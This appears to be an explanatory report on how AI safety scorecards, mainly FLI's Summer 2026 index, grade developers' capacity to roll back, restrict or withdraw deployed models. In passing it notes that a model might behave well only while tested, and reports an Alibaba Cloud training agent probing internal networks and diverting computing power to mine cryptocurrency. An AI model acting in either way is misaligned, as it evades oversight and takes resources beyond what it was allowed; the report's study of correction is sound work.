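# How AI developer safety indices measure capacity to correct deployed models

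## What correcting a deployed model involves

Outside organisations publish AI safety scorecards, which grade the companies that build large AI models. These organisations include the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies; SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates companies' risk management; and the Center for Research on Foundation Models at Stanford University. One of the many subjects they grade is correctability, a developer's ability to detect a fault in a model already in use and to restrict, replace or withdraw the model in time.

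Developers test models before release, but the tests miss some faults. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gave the first systematic account of what a company should do when a fault surfaces after release, and it offers several reasons to expect such faults. A model may interact badly with software it was not tested with, users may invent misuses that the testers did not think of, and a capable model might detect that it is being tested and behave well until the test is over. Models also change after release, as users connect them to tools and developers ship incremental updates that may not go through the original checks.

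*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) defines deployment as the release of an AI system as a standalone model, an application or a service. It treats internal deployment, in which a developer makes a model available only to its own staff, as a separate case about which outsiders know far less. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), developers now use their most capable models internally first, without external oversight.

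Most leading commercial models are hosted, meaning that their weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) stay on computers that the developer or a cloud partner controls. Users reach them through an app or an API, an interface that lets other software send requests to the model. Whoever controls those computers can change which model answers the next request. O'Brien and colleagues limit their scheme to models controlled this way.

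### The four steps of a correction

O'Brien and colleagues adapted their process from a US government guide to handling computer security incidents. The process has four phases, which are preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. In September 2025, the Chinese standards committee TC260 issued guidelines for generative AI services with a similar set of phases. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, trace the guidelines' four phases to China's national law on emergencies such as natural disasters and epidemics.

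Preparation for correcting a deployed model happens before anything goes wrong. Once a fault exists, correcting it takes four steps: someone detects the fault, someone with authority decides to act, engineers make the change, and someone confirms that it worked everywhere the model runs.

Detecting a fault is the job of whoever handles post-deployment monitoring, which means watching a model's use and behaviour after release. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a security operations centre, a team that typically works around the clock, though they say a trust and safety team could do much of this work. The team draws on automatic filters, repeated tests of the live model, user complaints, outside researchers and the press. It has to separate real incidents from approved tests and false alarms, and if alarms are too frequent, staff stop treating them as emergencies.

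Some harm builds up over many conversations without a single alarming event. Ziosi and colleagues cite the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, after ChatGPT had given him harmful advice in many separate chats over a period of months. A filter that checks one exchange at a time is poorly suited to catching such a pattern. They also argue that monitoring does little to reduce risk directly, and that its value depends on whether a signal reliably leads to human review, a restriction or a rollback in time to prevent harm.

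**Deciding to act.** An analyst takes the case to the head of the centre, who takes it to the chief information security officer, who may call an emergency meeting. Because each stage takes time, O'Brien and colleagues want companies to write down beforehand which findings trigger action and who may order it. They don't say how a company should divide that authority, but they mention the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to trigger a pause in production.

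In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a model starts giving answers unrelated to users' questions at one in the morning. An automatic limit, set at 3% unsatisfactory answers, cuts off everyone except a short list of essential customers. By five, the analysts suspect a hack, but the chief executive and the security chief are asleep. The playbook allows the team lead to shut the model down without asking anyone, and the team lead does so. If the playbook had required executive approval, the model would have kept running for the essential customers until an executive woke up.

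Money is the other source of delay. A company that pulls a model loses revenue, may breach contractual uptime guarantees, and may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta took down Galactica, a science model, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues observe that few products depended on either by then, and worry that companies will hesitate longer once other firms have built on their models.

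**Carrying out the change.** The developer's engineers do most of this work, but often not all of it. A cloud partner may hold its own copy of the weights, in which case the developer needs a contract that requires the partner to make the same change. The first step is to contain the problem, which can be as simple as disabling one account. Repairing the model comes next and may require further training. Customers with safety-critical uses need a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or a human operator.

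The design of a service can make its model harder to correct. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) requires that overseers be able to detect problems and intervene faster than the system acts, and that no technical or operational dependency prevent a safe rollback or an emergency shutdown. For an AI system that has escaped its operators' control entirely, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes harsher containment that targets the infrastructure the system needs to run.

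Developers also have to notify the authorities. Zhang and colleagues list the deadlines: 24 hours under California's SB 53 for an imminent risk of death or serious injury, 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act, and two days under the EU's Code of Practice for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. These deadlines apply only to reporting, so a company could meet all of them with the faulty model still in service.

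**Confirming that the repair worked.** The developer has to test the repaired model for the original fault and for any new ones the repair may have caused. O'Brien and colleagues say outside auditors should ideally be involved, and they want a very high bar for restoring a model that has proved capable of catastrophic failure. In the case of the sleeping executives, the company also declines to bring back any earlier version until it knows whether the earlier versions behave the same way, since the fault may predate the newer model.

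Checking that the change reached every copy depends largely on records. The developer needs a current list of who has access to the model and by what route, who holds the full weights, and whose computers the model runs on. Without this list, the developer may switch the model off in its own app but leave it running in a partner's app.

It is uncertain how well companies can do all this today. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes existing approaches to incident response (the people, plans and technical controls a company uses once it suspects harm) as not tailored to frontier AI. It calls for standard playbooks, practice exercises and tools that could automatically restore a system to a saved state known to be safe. Casper and Mindermann likewise report gaps between known incident response methods and what organisations have put in place.

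### The measures and what they cost users

Four measures come up repeatedly in discussions of correction. Unlike the others, deprecation usually happens for commercial or technical reasons.

| Measure | What the developer does | What it costs users |
|---|---|---|
| Capability restriction | Switches off or limits one function, such as web browsing or image editing, and keeps the model in service | They lose the function, including for harmless purposes |
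| Rollback | Replaces the model with an earlier version | They lose the newer version's improvements, and software tuned to it may misbehave |
| Withdrawal | Takes the model out of service because of a fault, a risk or an official order | They lose the service, and products built on it may stop working |
| Deprecation | Announces a date on which a version will retire | They must move to another version and test their software again, but they have notice |

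O'Brien and colleagues divide corrections into finer categories. Besides shutdown and limits on functions and uses, they include restrictions on particular users, such as blocking an account, and caps on how often anyone may query the model. A developer can combine these measures. If someone used a model to design a dangerous pathogen, for example, the company might keep the current model available to a few safety-critical customers and move everyone else to the previous generation until it had a fix. O'Brien and colleagues treat rollback as a fallback for users in such cases and don't give it a separate category.

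The milder measures also disrupt users. If a developer shortens the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, every prompt above the new limit fails. Withdrawing the model is by far the most disruptive measure, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that a sudden shutdown could lead to deaths in certain industries.

Deprecation is too slow to answer an acute harm, but it belongs on the list because a developer that has retired and deleted its older versions has no earlier version to roll back to. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on hosted AI platforms, puts deprecation with notice in the same group as rate limits, suspending a single customer and terminating the whole platform. It found four vendors that offered this group of controls, each only in part.

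### Why open weights rule out recall

A developer can do very little of this once it has published a model's weights for download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. OpenAI could withdraw a faulty update of GPT-4o in April 2025, but it could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

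*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do after release: monitor use, limit its rate, spot anomalies, investigate abuse, update safeguards, revoke access and discontinue the model. The developer loses all of these abilities for any copy that is downloaded. The new holder can remove the safety mechanisms and pass the modified model on without the developer's knowledge. A leak has the same effect as a deliberate release, so a closed developer's ability to correct its model depends partly on its security. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model reportedly leaked before its planned publication.

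The developer can still correct any version it hosts itself, publish a repaired model and warn users about the flaw. Platforms such as Hugging Face can also remove the faulty files, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers a significant barrier to casual malicious users. The report adds that developers cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt an update. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests indirect methods of detection: studying how people abuse comparable hosted models, monitoring modified versions that others have put online, and sharing warnings with other companies. It concedes that developers still cannot see much of the use.

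The more promising work comes before release. Casper and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a developer gives partial access first, watches for unexpected uses and can still change its plans. Another approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less dangerous knowledge for later users to recover. *Deep Ignorance* (Kyle O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) presents such filtering as a safeguard that resists tampering. Results so far are mixed, and Casper and colleagues cite another study that found one form of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. Both approaches aim to reduce the need for corrections after release. If a grader asks an open-weight developer about rollback, even a good answer can cover only the copies that the developer still hosts.

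### Four kinds of evidence

Outsiders see little of a developer's internal work, so they have to rely on a mix of stronger and weaker evidence to judge how well it can correct a deployed model. Suppose a fictional company, Tarn, runs an assistant on version 5 of its model and keeps version 4 in reserve.

A published policy is the weakest evidence that a developer can correct a deployed model. In its safety framework, its public policy on severe risks, Tarn promises to maintain the ability to return to an earlier version. Critics can hold Tarn to this promise, but it doesn't show that Tarn has built the system needed to keep it.

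A developer's claim to have the capability is slightly better evidence. Tarn's head of security writes to a grader that the company can move all users back to version 4 within 30 minutes. This claim is specific enough to be proved wrong and comes from a named person, but nobody outside the company has checked it.

A tested capability is stronger still. In March, Tarn holds a drill with an auditor present. Its own app switches to version 4 in 40 minutes, while a cloud partner that also hosts the model needs six hours. The auditor learns both facts, which the letter left out. But Tarn chose the date of the drill, so the result doesn't show how quickly the company would notice a real fault or how long its executives would debate it.

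The strongest evidence is an observed correction. In June, version 5 starts recommending dangerous doses of a common painkiller. Users post examples on Monday morning, and Tarn announces a rollback on Tuesday evening. On Wednesday, outside testers ask the same questions through the app, the API and the partner's service, and get safe answers from all three. Every step has happened under real conditions, and outsiders know when most of them took place.

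Observed corrections need careful interpretation. One episode covers only one sort of fault, and a company that has made many corrections may simply have released many faulty models. The testers also cannot tell whether Tarn's staff had spotted the problem a week earlier and kept quiet. Observed corrections are scarce, too. Ziosi and colleagues cite evidence that only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to any visible response.

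Turning such evidence into a grade raises two further problems, validity and reliability. Validity is whether a score measures what people take it to measure. Reliability is whether different scorers, or the same scorer at another time, would give the same score on the same evidence.

A score can be reliable without measuring the right thing. If a grader gave Tarn a point each time the word "rollback" appeared in its safety framework, the score would be almost perfectly reliable, because anyone can count words, but nearly worthless as a guide to whether Tarn can replace its model. By contrast, three engineers who studied the June episode and marked it out of ten would be judging the right thing, but they might well give it a 4, a 7 and an 8. Documents are easier to collect and to score consistently than drills or corrections, so a grader who wants scorers to agree has some reason to rely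 on documents, even though they are the weakest evidence available.

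## The FLI AI Safety Index and where correction enters its grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives nine AI companies letter grades for their safety practices. The Summer 2026 edition came out in July and is the fourth since November 2024. No later edition had appeared by early October.

The nine companies are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and the French developer Mistral. To choose them, FLI considered a public leaderboard of models in April 2026, which companies were still investing in frontier systems, and whether the list included a company from each of North America, Europe and Asia.

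### From evidence to grade

FLI's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026. Most of it came from documents the companies had published. The staff supplemented these with news reports and results on safety benchmarks (standard tests of how a model behaves). FLI also sent the companies a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

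The staff sorted this material under 37 indicators in six domains: Risk Assessment (six), Current Harms (nine), Safety Frameworks (four), Existential Safety (four), Governance & Accountability (four) and Information Sharing (ten). They prepared a grading sheet for each domain, defining the indicators, explaining why they matter and describing what each company has done.

Seven outside reviewers then read the sheets. They include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance institute at Oxford; and Sneha Revanur, founder of the campaign group Encode. FLI says it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that FLI has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns.

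The reviewers graded whole domains rather than individual indicators. For example, a reviewer read the evidence on all nine Current Harms indicators for OpenAI, then gave the company a single letter grade for that domain. FLI set no fixed weights within a domain, so each reviewer decided how much each indicator should count. Reviewers graded only the domains that matched their expertise.

FLI produced the published results by averaging the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averaging the six domain scores. It uses the American grade-point scale, on which an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0 and an F is 0, with steps for plus and minus. It keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential.

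| Company | Overall | Score | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
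| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The index appears to round scores down to the nearest letter grade. A B- starts at 2.7, so Anthropic's 2.66 earns a C+ even though it is much closer to a B-. OpenAI's 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, so the tables give it a C, though one passage in the full report gives it a C+.

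Rounding also explains why averaging the domain letters doesn't give the exact overall scores. Anthropic's six letters convert to 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, slightly below the published 2.66.

### The incident record

Major Safety Incidents & Response comes closest of the 37 indicators to measuring correctability. It is new in this edition and belongs to the Current Harms domain. It covers publicly reported incidents in which a company's AI products caused or could have caused serious harm, and it evaluates the company's response. FLI reasons that real failures test whether a company keeps its promises, so reviewers should see whether the company disclosed the harm and took corrective action.

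On the grading scale that FLI gave reviewers for this domain, an A means no meaningful safety failures, strong resistance to attack and negligible potential for harm. An F means widespread failures and uncontrolled serious harms. None of the grade descriptions mentions how a company responds to a failure or how fast. A generous reviewer might count a quick rollback as a sign that serious harms are under control, but another could follow the scale faithfully and give no credit for it.

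Anthropic has the best grade in the domain. According to its entry on the grading sheet, the company noticed suspicious activity in September 2025 and concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations, worked with the authorities and published a report, which some critics said had too little technical detail. These measures targeted particular users, and the entry lists no change to the model.

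The same entry includes an unconfirmed allegation that the US military used Claude in targeting a strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied this. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the system had been used. If that is right, the company lacked the information it would need to begin any correction.

OpenAI's entry is longer and less favourable. Before a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, twelve OpenAI employees reportedly flagged the suspect's conversations as a sign of imminent danger and recommended telling the police. The company banned the account but did not call the police. The suspect opened a second account, which OpenAI's systems missed, and killed eight people eight months after the ban. OpenAI later apologised and made its criteria for police referrals more flexible. Detection worked the first time, and the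 failures came afterwards, when someone with authority reportedly declined to act on the recommendation and nobody made sure the ban kept the user out.

Two families are also suing OpenAI over the deaths of their teenage sons, and both allege that the company had removed safeguards beforehand. In one of the cases, OpenAI replied that it had since updated the version involved and added safeguards developed with clinicians. The entry also mentions a 2025 rollback of a GPT-4o update, which OpenAI cited in its survey answers. This is the only case in the incident record of a live model being rolled back in response to a fault.

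Google DeepMind received the same C as OpenAI with much less evidence of correction. Its entry describes no product changes and consists of lawsuits over suicides and self-harm, most of them about Character.AI, a chatbot company founded by former Google employees. Google replied that Character.AI runs its own models. In the one case about Google's own Gemini chatbot, it said that Gemini had referred the user to a crisis line many times. Meta's entry also describes no product changes. It covers a New Mexico trial over child safety, which ended in $375 million in penalties, and allegations that Meta's chief executive approved romantic chatbots for minors.

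Among the lowest-graded companies, xAI has the record most relevant to correction. Its Grok chatbot produced sexualised images of real people, including children, on a large scale. The company first blamed its users, then announced a capability restriction that journalists found incomplete. Reviewers cited the images in explaining xAI's F.

Mistral also has an F, for different reasons. The incident in its entry is a theft of source code and training data by hackers, but FLI attributes the low grade mainly to poor benchmark results in its summary. DeepSeek's entry contains the quickest repair in the record. Security researchers found that anyone on the internet could access one of its databases, which held more than a million records. Somebody locked it within about half an hour of their warning, though DeepSeek never replied to them. The repair is some evidence about the company's engineers,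 but the fault lay in a database and had nothing to do with the model's behaviour.

The two remaining companies also had other kinds of incidents. A Chinese state agency accused Z.ai of collecting more user data than people had authorised. At Alibaba Cloud, an AI agent in training began probing internal networks and diverting computing power to mine cryptocurrency. The company's firewall detected this before its researchers did. Reviewers credited Alibaba with handling the problem properly, but the incident did not involve a released model.

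Only the entries for OpenAI and xAI describe a company changing a model in public use because of a fault. Survey claims about tested rollbacks and emergency drills appear next to Alibaba Cloud's incident, but they probably belong to Z.ai, since Alibaba Cloud did not answer the survey and FLI elsewhere praises Z.ai's incident response.

### Reporting, monitoring and written policy

Four other indicators touch on correction.

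Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications is one of the ten Information Sharing indicators. It evaluates a company's public commitments and its record of telling governments and other companies about serious incidents. For Information Sharing as a whole, Anthropic has a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a B-, and DeepSeek and Mistral each have a D-. It is hard to tell how much incident reporting contributed to these grades, because FLI's summary of the reviewers' comments deals mainly with published system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives its model), lobbying, and the gap between what executives say and what their companies do. FLI does advise OpenAI to promise to notify the authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold.

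FLI's **Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions** indicator covers only misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend, while a company's own staff use the model. It does not cover monitoring after public release, which brings different users and different faults. The tools may overlap, since a system that can interrupt a model inside the company might also work outside it.

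This indicator belongs to Existential Safety, the weakest domain, where no company scored above a D+. Reviewers acknowledged Google DeepMind's monitoring commitments and Meta's provisions on loss of control. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing these risks sensible but entirely inadequate. Another objected to relying on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, because "detection is not prevention." The objection is weaker for a model already in use, because detecting a problem is the first step in correcting it.

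Risk Treatment is the part of the Safety Frameworks domain where a company could write the most about correction. It covers containment, deployment safeguards, positive evidence that a system is safe, and continuous monitoring throughout the system's life. FLI borrowed the domain's structure from SaferAI, but FLI's own reviewers do the grading. The domain assesses published safety frameworks, which are the weakest kind of evidence about whether a deployed model can be corrected.

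Five companies have such a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Reviewers thought Anthropic's was the most detailed. They criticised the frameworks in general because the thresholds are rarely quantitative, so outsiders cannot tell what evidence would oblige a company to strengthen its safeguards. The four companies without a framework have only signed general commitments. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud still got a D-, partly because reviewers recognised their dedicated safety teams.

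Most harms in the incident record would also fall below the level these frameworks address. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One of Anthropic's two frameworks gives lower figures as examples, such as more than 50 deaths in a single incident or a billion dollars in damage. If a chatbot encourages one teenager's suicide, the harm falls below both levels. A company could therefore have an excellent plan for catastrophes without publishing one for the faults that developers have had to correct so far.

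**Risk Governance** bears on the decision to act. It examines whether a company has made someone clearly responsible for risk, whether independent people oversee the work, how strong its safety culture is, and whether it discloses incidents. The reviewers' findings are more specific here than elsewhere:

- At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer is accountable for the framework, and outsiders check that the company follows its procedures.
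- OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, but its leadership can overrule the group.
- At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which body could halt a deployment without the agreement of executives.
- Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment decisions.
- xAI names nobody with the authority to decide, and reviewers regarded its thresholds as effectively non-binding.

These findings directly concern a developer's ability to correct a deployed model. In O'Brien and colleagues' case, the team lead could stop the model at five in the morning, while the executives slept, only because the playbook allowed it. Google DeepMind may have an equivalent arrangement that it has not published.

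Reviewers were harsher about promises that companies had gone back on. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Pausing development of a new model is different from withdrawing an existing one, but the commercial pressure is similar, so a company that will not pause alone may also hesitate to withdraw a model.

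Deprecation hardly appears in the index, and none of the 37 indicators mentions it in its title or summary definition. It does come up in the evidence on fine-tuning, the further training that customers can give a model. FLI notes that OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service and that existing customers can use it until the underlying models are deprecated. One of those models, a small version of GPT-4.1, was due to shut down in October 2026. FLI presents this as evidence about whether customers can train away a model's safeguards. The scorecard has no obvious place to credit a company that gives a year's notice of every retirement and keeps its old versions ready for a rollback.

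### How far correction can move a grade

Major Safety Incidents & Response is one of nine indicators in its domain, and that domain is one of six. If every reviewer weighted the indicators in a domain equally, it would account for 1/9 × 1/6 = 1/54 of the overall grade, or just under 2%. Raising a company's grade on this indicator from an F (0) to an A (4.0) would then add 4.0/54, or about 0.07 points, to its overall grade.

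That small difference could change the grade of a company close to a boundary. It would lift xAI from 0.65 to 0.72, just above the 0.7 at which a D- begins. Most companies' letter grades would stay the same. The indicator also combines the harm done with the response to it. If a reviewer weighted the two equally, moving the response alone from worst to best would add less than 0.04 points.

The same calculation for the other four indicators gives a slightly odd result:

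| Indicator | Indicators in its domain | Share of overall grade | Gain from F to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major Safety Incidents & Response | 9 | 1/54 | 0.07 |
| Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications | 10 | 1/60 | 0.07 |
| Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions | 4 | 1/24 | 0.17 |
| Risk Treatment | 4 | 1/24 | 0.17 |
| Risk Governance | 4 | 1/24 | 0.17 |

Together the five make up about 16% of the grade, though most of what they cover does not concern correcting a released model. Risk Treatment and Risk Governance, which are based on published frameworks, each count more than twice as much as the record of what companies did after real harm. This seems to be an unintended result of how many indicators each domain contains. Information Sharing also has an indicator for answering FLI's own survey, which counts as much as reporting serious incidents to governments if indicators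 are weighted equally.

The real weights are unknown and may be very different. If a reviewer let incidents decide half of the Current Harms grade, the indicator's share would rise to 1/12 and the possible gain to 0.33 points. If incidents decided the whole domain grade, the gain would be 0.67. There is some reason to think reviewers gave incidents more than an equal share. FLI calls benchmark performance the clearest dividing line in the domain, but it also reports that documented harms lowered the grades of companies with strong benchmark results. OpenAI was among the strongest on the benchmarks and still got a C. The comments mostly emphasize the harms themselves, so even a heavily weighted incident record may contain little credit for correction. Outsiders cannot check this because individual grades are confidential and there are no scores for single indicators.

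### Unverified claims and legal context

FLI acknowledges that it depends on what companies choose to disclose. It cannot independently verify their claims, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. It also says it struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. For example, a company that practises rollbacks every month without disclosing it would look the same to FLI as one that has never tried a rollback.

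The scorecard omits some information because companies rarely disclose it. FLI gives the example of spending on model weight security, which correctability partly depends on.

FLI also accepts that its Current Harms domain is too narrow. One reviewer called it "not a fully representative assessment of current harm," and FLI says it probably understates the harm being done. FLI acknowledges that letting experts choose their own weights makes the grades less consistent.

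The grading sheets set the evidence beside relevant law and official guidance. For the United States, they refer to California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and for Europe, to the EU's Code of Practice. The Safety Frameworks sheet, for instance, has a column of measures from the EU code beside extracts from each company's framework. FLI describes this material as context. The material sets no grading thresholds, and FLI encourages reviewers to use their own judgment. A reviewer may therefore treat compliance with the law as an adequate standard or as a bare minimum, and readers cannot tell which from the published grade.

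FLI discusses China separately because companies there tend to follow government rules and standards, while American companies publish voluntary policies. Some of those rules bear directly on withdrawal. Chinese regulators can suspend a service, remove it from app stores or revoke its licence, and they can fine a company up to 5% of its turnover. FLI says the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect this regulatory environment and owe less to any safety leadership by the companies.

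### Mistral's objection

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that FLI's method penalises open models. It argued that open weights let businesses decide how to adapt and deploy its models and add the safety controls their circumstances require. It also said there is a risk in a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone, and that open models act as a check on their power. eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* reports that Mistral made a similar complaint to the news agency AFP, saying the framework does not suit the way it develops its models.

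Axios published the objection about open weights without a reply from FLI. In comments reported by eNCA, FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, did not address the objection but said he was very disappointed that Mistral came last, especially since Europe had been a leader in AI safety.

The objection has some basis in the indicators. One covers whether a developer prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning, and the sheet records that Mistral has released its frontier weights without such protection. But open weights can also help a company's grade, because developers get credit under the user privacy indicator if people can run their models on their own machines.

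Open weights also explain only part of Mistral's result. Z.ai publishes the weights of its frontier model and scored 0.88, ahead of xAI, which does not publish its frontier weights and scored 0.65. FLI criticises Mistral for having no safety framework, for weak benchmark results and for leaders who dismiss severe risks, all of which Mistral could change while keeping its weights open.

In effect, Mistral's argument leaves much of the work of correcting deployed models to its customers. A bank that runs a Mistral model on its own computers can switch it off or return to an earlier version without asking anyone, but it can correct only its own copy. FLI grades developers, so nothing the bank does can raise Mistral's grade.

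## The FLI survey question on rollback and emergency response

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also asks developers directly whether they can roll back a model. It does so in question 32 of the survey it emailed to companies on 20 April 2026. This is the only question about correcting a model that the public already uses, while 16 are about whistleblowing.

Companies could tick any of five boxes, tick "none of the above", or choose "other" and answer in their own words. By ticking a box, a company stated that it:

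- can return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, and has successfully tested a full rollback in the past 12 months
- can quickly tighten safeguards and restrict particular capabilities, such as web browsing, worldwide, and has successfully tested this in the past 12 months
- has held at least one full live emergency drill or simulation in the past 12 months
- has a written emergency plan for AI safety incidents, with a threshold that triggers it, a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster
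- has a 24-hour protocol and points of contact for reaching government agencies about specific risks, such as biological or cyber threats

The rollback and restriction tests also had to include models that the company's own staff use.

The written plan helps someone decide to act, and the rollback and restriction boxes concern carrying out the change, but no box covers detecting a fault or confirming that the repair worked. The wording also leaves unclear when the 12 hours begin, so a company that took three weeks to notice a dangerous fault and then 11 hours to replace the model could truthfully tick the rollback box.

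### The answers in 2026

Z.ai ticked all five boxes, including three that describe tests or drills, and added no explanation. FLI has only Z.ai's word that these took place, so the answer is a developer's claim, not proof of a tested capability.

There is some reason to believe Z.ai's answer. According to FLI's summary of Chinese rules, providers must promptly remove or disable unlawful AI-generated content, adjust their models where necessary and report the incident to the authorities. A company under those rules has good reason to practise corrections and to know which authorities to contact. The claim that it can roll back a model globally is harder to accept, because Z.ai publishes the weights of its frontier model and can roll back only the copies it hosts.

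OpenAI ticked none of the listed measures and chose "other". It wrote that it can rapidly roll back models worldwide and restrict functions such as tool use. It also described formal incident response plans, with thresholds for escalating a problem, response leads and staff on call. This overlaps with the listed measures on rollback, restriction and planning, but OpenAI gave no time limit for a rollback and did not mention drills or government contacts. In reply to another question, it said it had no written policy of notifying outside authorities when tests show that a model exceeds the company's own limit for unacceptable risk.

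Most of OpenAI's answer is also a developer's claim, but it includes the only observed correction in any company's answer, the April 2025 rollback of a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering. That rollback happened more than 12 months before FLI's evidence cut-off of 3 June 2026, and OpenAI mentioned no later test. The best evidence any company offered may therefore have been too old to satisfy the rollback box.

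Anthropic also chose "other". It referred FLI to its two published safety frameworks and its transparency web page. FLI's staff summarised the relevant part of one framework on a different grading sheet. Under Anthropic's procedure, staff identify possible incidents, notify an AI Incident Commander, assemble a team of specialists and report to the authorities within the legal deadlines. This procedure matches part of the survey's box on written plans. The summary doesn't cover rollbacks, drills or a round-the-clock roster.

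Google DeepMind and Meta returned the survey, but their cells for this question appear blank. FLI had told companies they could skip any question that was difficult or inconvenient to answer. Both companies did answer a question about their safety frameworks, with Google DeepMind saying it had implemented all of its framework and Meta saying it had implemented most of its own. The blank cells are not evidence for or against either company's ability to roll back a model.

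The other four companies returned no survey. Of the nine companies in the index, only Z.ai answered by ticking any of the five boxes.

### Z.ai's answers in Alibaba Cloud's row

FLI appears to have printed Z.ai's answers beside Alibaba Cloud's name. On the grading sheet for Major Safety Incidents & Response, Alibaba Cloud's row includes a passage headed "Internal Incident Response" that cites question 32 of the company survey. Its five statements match Z.ai's answers almost word for word.

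Alibaba Cloud did not return the survey, so it cannot have supplied them that way. FLI records the missing response in its methods description and under the survey engagement indicator. Z.ai's row, directly above, contains only the accusation about user data.

A layout mistake seems the most likely explanation. Z.ai's row is at the bottom of one page and Alibaba Cloud's is at the top of the next, so someone could easily have put the passage on the wrong side of the page break. Elsewhere in the report, FLI credits Z.ai with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure" but gives Alibaba Cloud no such credit.

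In the previous edition, Winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) correctly put Z.ai's answers in its row under Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications. FLI's staff also listed having a capability separately from having tested it, which turned Z.ai's five ticks into seven items. In the Summer 2026 edition, Z.ai's row for that indicator contains only a description of Chinese regulations, and its rows for both incident indicators contain nothing about its emergency response.

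Reviewers received both the survey results and the grading sheets, so they could have noticed the discrepancy. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a C- for Current Harms. Outsiders cannot tell whether the passage affected either grade.

### Earlier answers

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked the same question, with the same five checkboxes, in both 2025 editions of its index. Only three companies answered for the Summer edition, including Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI.

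| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Four boxes, all except the live drill | All five boxes | All five boxes |
| OpenAI | Own words | Own words | Own words |
| xAI | Two boxes, rollback and capability restriction | Appears blank | No survey |
| Anthropic | No survey | Referred to published documents | Referred to published documents |
| Google DeepMind | No survey | Appears blank | Appears blank |
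| Meta | No survey | No survey | Appears blank |
| DeepSeek | No survey | No survey | No survey |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not in the index | No survey | No survey |
| Mistral | Not in the index | Not in the index | No survey |

Companies returned 13 surveys over the three editions. Only four had any of the five boxes ticked, three from Z.ai and one from xAI. No company chose "none of the above".

xAI's answers dwindled over the year. In Summer 2025 it claimed to have tested both a rollback within 12 hours and a capability restriction, but it did not claim a drill, a written plan with a duty roster, or contacts in government. The same survey gives a possible reason. xAI reported three full-time staff on its AI safety team and one on product safety, and four people could hardly keep a roster going day and night, although xAI could have drawn on other engineers. In Winter 2025 it returned the survey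 but apparently left this question blank. By Summer 2026 it had stopped replying to the survey.

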